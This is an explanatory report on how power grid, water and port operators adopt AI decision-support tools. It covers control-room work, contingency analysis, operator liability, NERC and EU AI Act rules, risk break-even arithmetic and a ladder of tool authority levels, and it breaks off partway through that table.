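# How power grids, water systems and ports adopt AI decision support when someone must answer for failures

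## What control rooms do and where AI advice enters

A control room is a place where a few people monitor and control a physical network too large for anyone to see directly, such as a region's power lines, a city's pumps and reservoirs, or the ships approaching a harbour. The operator is the person at the desk who decides and acts. The operating company is the utility, grid company, port authority or terminal company that employs the operator and runs the infrastructure. Operators have used software to measure and simulate these networks for decades. Operating companies are now adding decision-support tools, which use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast, warn or recommend, while a person still decides and people still answer for the result.

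Most research on operators at work concerns power grids. A handful of field studies cover water systems. The published material on ports is largely rules and training texts, which seldom describe what operators actually do.

### From the sensor to the desk and back

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and operate physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller works out a response from the reading and a target value, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a circuit breaker) carries it out. Loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, and many run without human attention.

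Operators mostly work one layer up, through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which collects readings from scattered sites, displays them in one place and sends commands back. An operator uses it to check the state of the network, decide whether anything needs doing, and act. For some actions, the operator still telephones a field crew, who drive out to turn a crank by hand.

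### The grid: acting on failures that have not happened

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) reviews how North American operators run the high-voltage network. Even a small or mid-sized transmission company receives thousands of measurements every few seconds. Operators monitor the power flowing on each line and transformer, the voltage at each substation, and which breakers are open. Every line has a thermal limit because too much current heats the wire, which then sags and may touch a tree.

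Under the N-1 rule, the grid must remain within safe limits even after the loss of any single component. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 70% of their capacity. Both are within their limits, but if one fails, its load moves to the other, which then carries about 140% of its capacity. An automatic device soon disconnects that line too, and its load moves to other lines. A regional blackout can begin this way.

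If *n* identical lines share a load equally, each at a fraction *x* of its limit, losing one raises the load on each of the others to *nx*/(*n* − 1) of its limit. The remaining lines stay within their limits only if *x* is at most (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is half for two lines and two thirds for three. In Anderson and colleagues' example, a third parallel line was out of service. With all three running, the same power would have loaded each to about 47%, and losing any one would not have overloaded the other two.

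Real networks have more paths than this, so software does the calculation. Contingency analysis removes each component from a model of the grid in turn and recalculates the flows. For the two lines above, it gave an overload of 34.8%, compared with the mental estimate of 40%. A large region may need more than 9,000 such cases in each run. North American standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, and most companies do one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if a run fails.

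Grid operators first use measures that cost nothing: switching lines in or out, connecting equipment that raises or lowers voltage, and adjusting generators' voltage targets. They then turn to measures that cost money, mainly changing which power stations run and how much they generate. As a last resort, they cut off customers. During a violent windstorm in Ohio in June 2022, operators called for 500 megawatts of cuts to prevent cascading failures.

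Operators must clear the most serious limit violations, those that could bring down a whole region, within 15 minutes. Other problems allow half an hour. Some remedies are slow, so an operator who notices a problem late has fewer of them left. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the French grid company RTE, points out that switching a line is quick but starting a power station can take hours.

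Experienced operators usually recognise a pattern from earlier events, think of one action that would fit, and test it in their heads or in a simulator. They move to another only if the first fails, rather than comparing all the options. Anderson and colleagues take this account from research on firefighters. It matters for AI advice because existing software is good at predicting what would break but offers much less help with what to do. At RTE, operators mostly search for a remedy by hand, according to Marot and colleagues.

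### Water: slow routines, sudden exceptions

A water operator watches tank levels, pressures, flows and chemical readings, and can start pumps, move valves and change chemical doses. Much of this work is slow and routine. In one Kentucky plant's *Daily Operating Procedures* (2018), the day shift starts by checking chemical feeders, pumps and mixer speeds, then moves on to chlorine readings from six parts of the network. The procedures also call for a turbidity (cloudiness) reading at the filters every four hours.

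Operators sometimes have only minutes to respond when something goes wrong. South Platte Water Renewal Partners' *SPWRP Operators Keep Water Renewal Running* describes a night-shift alarm at a Colorado wastewater plant that takes in 15 million gallons a day. All the inlet pumps have failed, and untreated water will back up into other parts of the plant in about four minutes.

*Human Factors in Urban Water System Safety* (Cloete, Horberry and Head, 2012) describes five three-hour observation sessions in a bulk-water control room in Queensland, Australia. Telephone calls dominated the operators' work. They used the SCADA screens while talking, without suitable headsets, and took notes by hand that they typed up later. Sometimes one person ran the control room alone.

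The same study describes a 2009 failure that occurred even though the sensors worked. A treatment plant was offline for maintenance, but its new fluoride equipment kept dosing, and 400,000 litres of drinking water with far too much fluoride went to nearby homes. An alarm sounded early, but an operator at another plant acknowledged it and did nothing further, knowing that the plant was shut and had been sending false fluoride alarms for days. Given that knowledge, it was reasonable to infer that this alarm was false too.

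### Ports: control by radio

Many ports and busy straits have a vessel traffic service, a shore centre that follows ships by radar, VHF radio and the identification signals that ships broadcast. The 2008 manual from IALA, the international body for marine aids to navigation, covers all three methods. The centre assembles a surface picture of vessels and their movements. The 1997 *Guidelines for Vessel Traffic Services* from IMO, the United Nations' shipping agency, called this the traffic image, though they have since been superseded. At Dover and Falmouth, the work ranges from taking routine ship reports to handling a grounding, a ferry fire or swimmers in the Channel, according to HM Coastguard's *Vessel Traffic Service Operators*.

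Vessel traffic operators can influence ships only by speaking to them, and how binding a message is depends on its type. In JICA's *Vessel Traffic Service (VTS) Standard Phrases*, training material from Japan's development agency, operators state the type first, saying "warning" before reporting an obstruction and "instruction" before ordering a ship not to cross the fairway. Under IALA's draft *Revision of Guideline 1089* (2020), ships should take advice into account and comply with instructions unless they have a safety or marine environmental reason not to. The ship's master keeps ultimate responsibility for safe navigation throughout.

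Published decision times for these centres are hard to find, but closing speeds give a rough idea. Two ships meeting head-on at 12 knots each close a gap of one nautical mile in two and a half minutes. The crew has to receive and understand the operator's message early enough for a heavy ship to turn.

### Automatic control is older than AI

These networks have long run some functions without human action. A protection relay, for example, is a device that disconnects a line or transformer when a measured value crosses a set threshold, without waiting for an operator's approval. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) lists other functions that grid companies have automated in recent decades: adjusting generators to keep supply and demand in balance, reconnecting lines after a brief fault, and running preset emergency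 schemes. Water plants have controllers that follow fixed logic. People are too slow or too inconsistent for some of these jobs.

Whether a tool is decision support or automatic control therefore depends on where its output goes, not on how complex the software is. A simple relay is automatic control because it acts directly on equipment. Even a very complicated neural network is decision support if it only ranks possible remedies on a screen and leaves the operator to act. For each use, the company chooses the tool's authority level, which sets how far it may go beyond displaying advice.

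Alarm filtering is one place where the boundary between advice and decision is unclear. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) proposes alarm systems that would suppress nuisance alarms and hide information the operator does not need. There is good reason for this, since a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. But a filter that hides the wrong alarm has in effect made a decision that the operator cannot review.

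### Four kinds of tool under one name

"AI" in a control room can mean at least four things, and they go wrong differently.

Forecasting models estimate a future quantity, such as tomorrow evening's demand or the output of a wind farm three hours from now. Many are ordinary statistical models that have been in use for years. Their errors are comparatively easy to measure because operators can later compare the forecast with the actual value.

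Anomaly detectors learn what normal readings look like and flag departures from them. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, gives the invented example of a tool that warns of a generator failure 30 days ahead. A detector can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and the Queensland fluoride case suggests that enough false alarms lead to missed faults.

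Optimisers search for actions. Twenty switches that can each be open or closed allow more than a million combinations, more than anyone can try by hand on a shift. Cassiadoro and colleagues found that operators underuse switching to reroute power because their usual software cannot analyse the possibilities. Operators can test an optimiser's proposal in their existing simulator before acting on it. A proposal that works in the model may still be wrong for the real grid if the model has a breaker in the wrong position.

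Language models, the technology behind chatbots, retrieve and summarise text. This could help operators in control rooms. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that operators often consult several procedures during a single event, and that some of these procedures conflict. But a language model can produce plausible falsehoods, and it may answer the same question differently on two occasions. CISA places such models mainly in business offices, away from the control layers, and advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

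Products increasingly combine these. For instance, a language model may explain an optimiser's proposal, though a fluent explanation does not improve the proposal itself. CISA also treats AI agents, which can start actions on their own, as a separate class. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

### Why operating companies want help now

On the grid, the main pressure is the move to wind and solar power. Their output follows the weather, so flows change faster and in less familiar patterns, and remedies that worked last year may no longer work. Wind and solar sites are also in new places, often at the edges of the network, where lines were not built to carry so much power. When a line reaches its limit, which is called congestion, the operator must reroute power or pay a different generator to run. New lines are hard to get approved, and building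 them makes matters worse for a while because crews need existing lines switched off while they work. Each of these outages leaves the grid less able to withstand another line failing.

Marot and colleagues at RTE expected operators to need a hundred to a thousand times more data to maintain their ability to anticipate events, and argued that adding more screens was no longer a workable way to present it. They hoped an AI assistant could hold the rise in operating costs to a few percent, when those costs might otherwise double. They were designing such an assistant and had not measured any saving.

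The Queensland water company had inherited five separate SCADA systems through a merger, and faults often set off many alarms at once.

The loss of experienced staff is often given as a reason for adopting AI, though there is less evidence for it. WWD's trade magazine article *SCADA Screen Optimization* quotes a practitioner, Studnicka, on veterans noticing things no screen displays, such as a motor that sounds wrong or the smell of a burning bearing. He wants that knowledge passed on to new operators and warns against relying too much on technology. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the argument, that AI can replace lost expertise, because a tool trained on SCADA data cannot recover what the sensors never recorded.

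### Why nobody can simply try it and see

Companies that run operational technology (OT) cannot test a new feature as a software company can, by showing it to one user in a hundred and withdrawing it if complaints come in. Many OT processes run continuously. NIST notes that companies must often plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and that restarting a component, the usual fix in an office, may be unacceptable. A grid company also cannot confine the experiment to a small group of customers, because switching one line on an interconnected grid changes the flow on others, some of which belong to a neighbouring company.

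Some mistakes also cannot be undone. When voltage is already too high, a small surge from switching elsewhere can instantly and permanently damage a transformer. Utilities cannot recall unsafe water after people have drunk it. A power failure can stop water treatment and sewage pumping, so the harm can spread beyond the company that caused it.

Even a company willing to accept these risks might not learn from a live trial how the tool handles the situation it was bought for. Cassiadoro and colleagues observe that some of the most consequential tasks in a grid control room are so rare that an operator may go a whole career without performing them. A trial could run for a year without any of these tasks coming up.

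## Who answers for a bad decision and what a failure costs

A live trial may never include the situations that matter most, so an operating company has to settle in advance who will answer if the tool is wrong. In a hypothetical case, an optimiser recommends opening a line on a hot evening to relieve congestion elsewhere. The operator tests this in a simulator and finds no violation, because the simulator and the optimiser share a grid model that shows one breaker in the wrong position. The shift supervisor agrees, and the operator opens the line. Twenty minutes later another line fails, its load shifts to a path nobody expected, and a city loses power until morning.

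Each party stands to lose something different: the supplier that wrote the optimiser, the company that maintained the model, the two people who approved the action, and the regulator that oversees the company.

### The people at the desk

The rules are most explicit in North America. Congress made grid standards compulsory in 2005, two years after a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people. The law requires a designated body to develop and enforce mandatory reliability standards, according to *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021) from FERC, the US federal energy regulator. That body is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

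Under NERC's standard PER-003, a company may let only people with a valid NERC certificate operate the high-voltage network in real time. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training. An operator who loses it cannot work in the same role at any North American grid company.

NERC's certification rules allow it to suspend or revoke an operator's certificate only for serious misconduct, such as cheating in the examination, or wilful, gross or repeated negligence and violations. The operator in the invented case checked the proposal in the simulator before acting, and so would probably keep the certificate after a single bad outcome. The more immediate risk comes from the employer, which can take the operator off shift, order retraining or dismiss them. Companies seldom publish such cases, and nobody seems to have a good count of them.

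If a decision turns out badly, an operator who followed an AI tool's recommendation also cannot point to a duty to obey, as they could if they had followed another control room's instruction. NERC's glossary defines an "Operating Instruction" as a command by operating personnel responsible for the grid in real time. Under the standard TOP-001, a company that receives one from the control room responsible for its area must comply, unless that is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. A software recommendation is not a command by operating personnel, so following it is the operator's choice.

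The shift supervisor's position is less clearly defined, because NERC writes its standards for companies and lets them set their own ranks. A certified supervisor can lose their certificate on the same terms as the operator. The supervisor may also have to explain to their employer why the shift was using the tool that evening and whether anyone had reason to distrust the model. Some shifts have no supervisor to share the decision; in the Queensland water control room described earlier, one person sometimes worked alone.

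### Fines, refused costs and damages

The company pays the fines for breaking a reliability standard. In January 2025, FERC raised the maximum fine from $1,544,521 to $1,584,648 per violation per day, and the online federal code, eCFR, still listed that amount in August 2026. At that rate, a single violation lasting 30 days could cost up to about $47.5 million. The maximum that applies is the one in force on the day the regulator assesses the penalty, even if the violation happened years earlier.

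After a blackout, a company is in violation only if NERC or FERC finds that it broke a particular standard, for example by failing to assess the state of the grid every half hour. Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout that began when one of its engineers made the mistake of disabling protective relays while tracing a fault.

A utility generally cannot pass such a fine on to its customers. Regional grid companies without shareholders are an exception because they have nobody else to charge, and FERC considers their requests case by case.

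Cost recovery can involve much larger sums. A state regulator decides which of a utility's costs go into customers' bills, usually by testing whether the decision behind them was prudent, meaning reasonable given what the company knew at the time. In a July 2026 case that did not involve AI, Connecticut's regulator, PURA, allowed the utility Eversource to recover about $861 million in storm costs but refused the interest it wanted on them. Connecticut Attorney General William Tong, who opposed the interest charge, put it at hundreds of millions of dollars in *Attorney General William Tong Responds to Final PURA Decision* (2026). He argued in *Attorney General Tong Urges PURA to Reject Interest Payments* that a utility earns no interest on costs until the regulator has found them prudent.

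After the hypothetical blackout, a prudence review would probably examine much more than the operator's actions that evening. The regulator could ask how the company chose the optimiser, what tests it ran, who kept the breaker positions up to date and what staff knew about the tool's limits. Without records made at the time, the company would have little evidence to support its answers.

Customers who sue for damages have to prove more. American utilities' terms of service commonly exclude liability for outages caused by ordinary carelessness, but not for those caused by gross negligence. Plaintiffs sometimes prove gross negligence. During the New York blackout of July 1977, a dispatcher at the state power pool telephoned Con Edison's system operator and urged him to cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, but the operator waited too long. A grocery chain sued over its losses,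 and in 1981 New York's highest court upheld a jury's finding that Con Edison had been grossly negligent.

### What suppliers keep out of the contract

Con Edison could not have passed its costs on to a software company, and a utility today would struggle to do so even if the software were at fault. Signed contracts for control-room tools are rarely public, but under the software industry's usual terms, the supplier does not guarantee that a forecast or recommendation is correct, and the customer is responsible for decisions made with it. These terms also exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits and third-party claims, and cap the supplier's remaining liability, often at the past twelve months' fees.

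Suppose the optimiser costs €1 million a year and a blackout costs €1 billion. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, the supplier pays at most 0.1% of the loss. Large utilities can negotiate a higher cap, and many legal systems do not let a supplier exclude liability for deliberate wrongdoing. But a software firm with revenues of €20 million cannot pay €1 billion, whatever its contract says. It can also fairly argue that the customer controls the data, the grid model and staff training.

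European law will soon limit these exclusions for some victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and stops manufacturers from using contracts to exclude liability to people their products injure. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not a factory's lost production or a grid company's lost revenue, which together could be most of what a blackout costs.

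### Regulators ask what is running

Members of a regulator can lose their positions after a failure, though nobody fines the regulator itself. All three members of the Public Utility Commission of Texas resigned in the weeks after the winter blackouts of February 2021. This risk gives commissioners one reason to want to know about a technology before it fails.

On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on how they use AI and which types they use, such as machine learning or generative AI. Officials described the order as one of the first of its kind in the United States (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, accepted that some uses may bring customers a net benefit. Dennis DiBari of the Department of Public Service called the possible failure or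 misconfiguration of these systems "a new risk category". The review covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

WXXI News lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses of AI, mostly not closely tied to control-room operations. The reports may show how much further the use of AI extends. Utilities had 60 days to file the first reports, so they were due in mid-November. No press account of their contents seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

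Connecticut is at an earlier stage, with a request but no order yet. In October 2026 Tong and the state's Consumer Counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned PURA to investigate AI in electric, gas and water systems. They cited statements by Eversource and Avangrid, another energy company, about adopting AI tools (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). They want details of each system, the level of human oversight, the rules for its use and the outside vendors involved. In WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, Tong argues that adoption is moving faster than the ability to understand and control the risk.

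Neither action changes who is liable, but both could produce evidence for a later dispute. A utility that has told its regulator that an operator reviews every recommendation may later have to show that the operator had enough time to review them.

### Is an advisory tool a safety component in Europe?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. For infrastructure, this class covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Ports and shipping are not on the list. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component but did not change the list of sectors.

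Some port equipment may count as high-risk by another route. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk class in May 2026, and their road-traffic examples include a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides. Port cranes are machinery, which has its own EU safety law. Under the July amendment, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that law, to apply by August 2028. A tool that advises ships on when to enter a harbour fits neither the road-traffic example nor the machinery category.

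The draft guidelines also limit the infrastructure category to users that a government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate directive on resilience, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company and unregulated at a small local one. A company that prefers to keep its designation confidential can require a compliant product in its procurement documents.

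The amended EU AI Act has no exemption for tools that only advise control-room staff, so these tools can be classified as high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency and similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the draft guidelines, having a person make the final decision does not change the classification, because human oversight is itself one of the duties that come with high-risk status.

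The draft examples are nonetheless kind to most advisory tools. These come from European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of the Commission's help desk for the Act:

| Tool | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting for grid optimisation | Not high-risk | Separate systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance every 15 minutes, under human supervision | Not high-risk | No direct link to potential harm |
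| Warnings of coming outages, sent to the grid control centre | Not high-risk | One precaution among several; does not act by itself |
| Anomaly detection to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | High-risk | Listed without a separate explanation |
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | High-risk | Meets the definition of a safety component |

These examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission puts anomaly detection inside the class when it supports decisions about grid stability. A few lines later, it excludes anomaly detection on grid data if an operator checks the results, because the tool then only enriches the operator's decision. Supporting a decision and enriching one are hard to tell apart, and a supplier's product could fit both examples.

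The Commission's reasoning on outage warnings is also thin. It observes that a false warning creates no outage, but does not discuss the unnecessary switching that a false warning might prompt, or the outages that the tool fails to predict after operators have come to rely on it.

The strictest reading of "safety component" comes from products outside the control room. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an optimiser that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The draft treats it as a safety component, even if the manufacturer describes its purpose only as efficiency, because its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. By analogy, a switching optimiser that could contribute to a city blackout should count too. One could object that the gas optimiser acts on the flame directly, while an operator,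 a simulator and the protection relays all stand between the switching tool and a blackout. That objection is somewhat persuasive, but much less so if the simulator shares the tool's faulty model.

A tool that forecasts demand or finds cheaper ways to run the grid is therefore probably outside the high-risk class. It is unclear whether the class includes a tool that operators depend on to notice danger or to choose the action that keeps the grid stable. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so even the final version will not settle the question.

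### What the Act asks for, and when

If a tool is high-risk, most of the duties fall on the "provider", generally the company that develops it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists the main ones: assess and reduce the product's risks, write detailed technical documentation, check and declare that the product conforms, attach the CE mark and register the product in an EU database. The "deployer", here the operating company, must manage the risks of using the tool and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act also requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

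An operating company can become a provider without meaning to if it puts its own name on a supplier's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a general-purpose tool for a high-risk use. A grid company that uses a commercial language model to build an assistant for handling emergencies could become a provider in the third way.

Under the July amendment, the original supplier must give such a company documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. The supplier has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough. The operating company would then have all the duties of a developer for a model whose training it knows little about.

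These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Parliament and the Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They said they did so because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A system that reaches the market before December 2027 is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. If the intended users are public authorities, the supplier and users must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could affect some publicly owned utilities. A private grid company that installs a detector in November 2027 could run it for years without the duties applying. The company would also have a reason to avoid changing the design, even though the tool needs updating as the grid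 changes. It is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant design change.

### How much added risk cancels the savings?

The law allocates losses after a failure. Before buying the tool, the company also needs to know how large a risk its benefits could justify. The figures here are illustrative. A tool saves *S* = €20,000 a day, a blackout costs *C* = €1 billion, and the tool raises the chance of a blackout on any given day by *p*. The expected daily gain is

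*S* − *pC*

which falls to zero when

*p* = *S*/*C* = 20,000/1,000,000,000 = 1/50,000.

Put another way, the tool saves €7.3 million a year, and one additional blackout every 137 years wipes that out.

No company could observe such a rate directly. By a standard statistical rule, a company would need about 150,000 days (some 410 years) without an event to show with 95% confidence that the event's daily chance is below 1 in 50,000. This assumes the grid would never black out for any other reason.

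The result looks less hopeless when broken into steps. If the tool makes 40 recommendations a day, it breaks even at one blackout per two million recommendations. But most bad recommendations don't cause a blackout, because the operator rejects them or the grid has room to spare. If only one in a thousand does, the tool can make one bad recommendation in 2,000, or about one every 50 days, and still break even. A company could measure that rate. However, it depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-thousand assumption, which fails on evenings like the one in the invented case, when the safeguards share the same wrong data.

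The tool can also make blackouts less likely. If its warnings lower the daily chance of a blackout by 1 in 50,000, they are worth another €20,000 a day, as much as the original saving. A company that refuses the tool keeps whatever risk it already had.

So far the sums treat society as one party that receives all the savings and bears all the losses. The company's own break-even point is different. If it keeps a share *k* of the savings and bears a share *l* of the blackout's cost, it breaks even at

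*p* = *kS*/(*lC*)

which is *k*/*l* times the figure for society. A company that keeps half the savings but would pay only 5% of the loss, because its terms of service protect it from most claims, could accept ten times too much risk: 1 in 5,000 per day. One that must hand all the savings to its customers gains nothing from the tool, and on this reckoning should accept no added risk at all. Regulators influence both shares, through the rules on bills and on cost recovery.

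### Blame for following and blame for refusing

For the operator, *k* is close to zero. The savings go to customers or shareholders, while the operator could lose their certificate and job over a failure and would have to live with the memory of it. Ignoring the tool is often risky for operators too, so it doesn't follow that they will always be cautious and ignore it, though people often conclude this.

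An operator will be blamed for following bad advice without checking it, and also for overriding good advice that was on the screen. In 1977 the good advice came from a person on the telephone, and the failure to act on it in time still led to a finding of gross negligence against the company. An AI tool also leaves a time-stamped record of what it recommended. Operators get no credit for rejecting bad advice, because nothing happens and usually nobody can prove that anything would have.

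A small calculation shows which way this pushes. Let *q* be the operator's own estimate of the chance that the advice is right, *F* the personal cost of following bad advice, and *R* the personal cost of refusing good advice. An operator who thought only of blame would follow the tool when (1 − *q*)*F* is less than *qR*, that is, when

*q* > *F*/(*F* + *R*).

If following bad advice does an operator four times as much harm as refusing good advice, the operator wants to be more than 80% sure that the advice is good before following it. If refusing good advice is four times worse, the threshold drops to 20%, and the operator will follow some advice that they think is probably wrong. A company can unintentionally cause this, for instance by requiring operators to give a written reason when they override advice but not when they accept it.

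Some experimental evidence supports the second pattern, though it comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge, as jurors might, a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. The participants were members of the public reading short scenarios, and a grid regulator with months to investigate may judge differently. But if regulators judge even somewhat similarly, an operator who wants to avoid blame has a reason to follow the tool's advice, especially when it recommends the standard action.

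A company can benefit from this arrangement even when its operators do not. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they only partly controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An operator is in that position if they have two minutes to approve a recommendation and no independent way to check it.

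Neither blame-driven threshold closely reflects what is good for the grid. In the break-even example, a good recommendation saves €500 (€20,000 divided by 40), while following a bad one carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €1 billion loss, an expected cost of €1 million. Using those sums for *F* and *R* gives a threshold of 99.95%, so even the operator who insists on 80% accepts advice far too readily. Within an hour, the same operator may see a warning of an imminent blackout on the same screen, and ignoring good advice is then the more expensive mistake. If acting on a false warning costs €200,000 in extra generation and ignoring a true one costs €1 billion, the operator should act on any warning with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being true.

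## Choosing a first use and limiting what the tool may do

Few operators could apply two standards at one screen for a whole shift, following cost-saving advice only when it is nearly certain but acting on blackout warnings even when they are doubtful. The operating company can make this easier by choosing a first use in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to catch, and by deciding in advance what the tool may do.

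### Six questions, in order

1. Has the company measured an operating problem?
2. Would a conventional tool solve it?
3. How bad could a wrong answer be?
4. Can people reverse the effects?
5. Do they have time to check the answer first?
6. Can an independent calculation check it?

A measured problem might be the hours that analysts spend on a task or the average error in a forecast. In its invented example of a tool that predicts generator failures, CISA sets the targets before anyone picks a product: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. A company with no figures from before it adopted the tool will struggle to show later that the tool helped, including at a prudence review. The example lists only the risk of replacing equipment too early and omits the risk that the tool misses a failure.

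The second question can end the process before a company has spent much on it. CISA advises companies to consider established technology before anything more complex. In its guidance on AI agents, Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) suggests that companies also consider dropping low-value tasks altogether. For example, if half the errors in a form are empty boxes, a company can prevent those errors without AI by making the form reject empty boxes.

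The other four questions matter more than the tool's accuracy. Suppose a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, checks miss a share *m* of those errors, and each missed error costs *C*. The expected loss per case is *emC*. If a document search is wrong 5% of the time, checks miss 10% of its errors, and each missed error costs €1,000, the expected loss is €5 per search. An emergency tool might be wrong only 1% of the time, but if hurried checks miss half its errors and each missed error costs €10 million, the expected loss is €50,000 per use, which is 10,000 times as much as for the document search.

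An independent check needs separate data as well as separate software. The simulator in the hypothetical blackout was not independent because it shared the optimiser's grid model.

### Four candidates

Operators can use a language model to find the passage they need in their company's procedures, such as the one that covers a failing transformer. Salah Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that such searches now take seconds instead of minutes at CAISO, which runs most of California's grid. Khuhro works for OATI, which supplied the software. Ordinary keyword search may be enough for a company with few procedures and clear titles. A wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, and operators can usually catch it by opening the cited page. Omissions are harder to catch, because if two procedures conflict and the tool finds only one, the page it cites will still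 look correct.

**Demand forecasting** is among the uses of AI that utilities have already taken up, according to Wilden (2026) in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. Companies can measure forecast errors every day, but most already have a forecasting model, so a new one has to beat it on the same days. CAISO is making this comparison for a related forecast, of spare generating capacity, according to Khuhro. The stakes are moderate. An error of 2% on an evening when demand is 40,000 megawatts is 800 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station, but operators who notice a few hours ahead can usually start other plants or buy power from neighbours, at extra cost. They can check the forecast against a second one beforehand and against actual demand afterwards.

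In outage review, analysts check requests to switch off lines and power stations for maintenance, looking for errors and conflicts. The work is repetitive and easy to time, and analysts usually have at least a day to do it. Approving the wrong outage can leave the grid one failure away from an overload. The grid company can withdraw approval until work starts, but after that a crew may need hours to put the equipment back together. Other checks follow the review. CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026), a presentation by the part of the company that oversees grid reliability across much of the western United States, describes a contingency analysis run the day before and a new procedure on when an operator must give verbal approval before a planned outage starts.

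Operators need help with emergency switching because existing software predicts overloads much better than it finds remedies. But opening the wrong line can start a cascade, and closing it again does not restore the lines that have since disconnected. Under RC West's procedures, operators who cannot show within 15 minutes that an apparent danger is false must begin countermeasures, short of cutting off customers. After 30 minutes, they must declare the grid insecure. Contingency analysis offers an independent but imperfect check. RC West's software analyzes more than 10,000 cases per run, and in 2025 a monthly average of one to four cases per run failed to produce an answer.

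Outage review and procedure lookup are therefore good first uses, as is forecasting if the existing forecasts are poor. Emergency switching should be confined to a simulator for now. In July 2026, AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* described plans by a US national laboratory and Amazon to use the laboratory's own operations centre to test AI help for fast-moving emergencies.

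Companies do not always treat forecasts and real-time recommendations as separate uses. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, presents better forecasts and faster real-time recommendations as benefits of the same technology. Both do come from the same technology, but a company has far more time to discover a bad forecast than a bad recommendation in an emergency.

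### A ladder of authority levels

After choosing a use, the company has to set the tool's authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for running computer services, defines authority by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. By this definition, a tool that chooses its own searches but can only read data has no more authority over equipment than a search box.

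A ladder for control rooms could have six levels. The example is a line that is close to overloading.

| Authority level | What the tool does | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Finds the procedure for that line | Answers match the source text, and searches find every relevant procedure |
| Flag | Warns that the line will overload by 18:00 | Rates of missed problems and false alarms |
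| Recommend | Proposes opening a particular switch | Proposals work in an independent simulation, including on unusual days |
| Prepare an action for approval | Fills in the switching command for the operator to confirm | The command matches the proposal, and operators have the time and information to refuse it |
| Act unless vetoed | Opens the switch after ten minutes if nobody objects | Operators on busy shifts notice bad actions and stop them in time |
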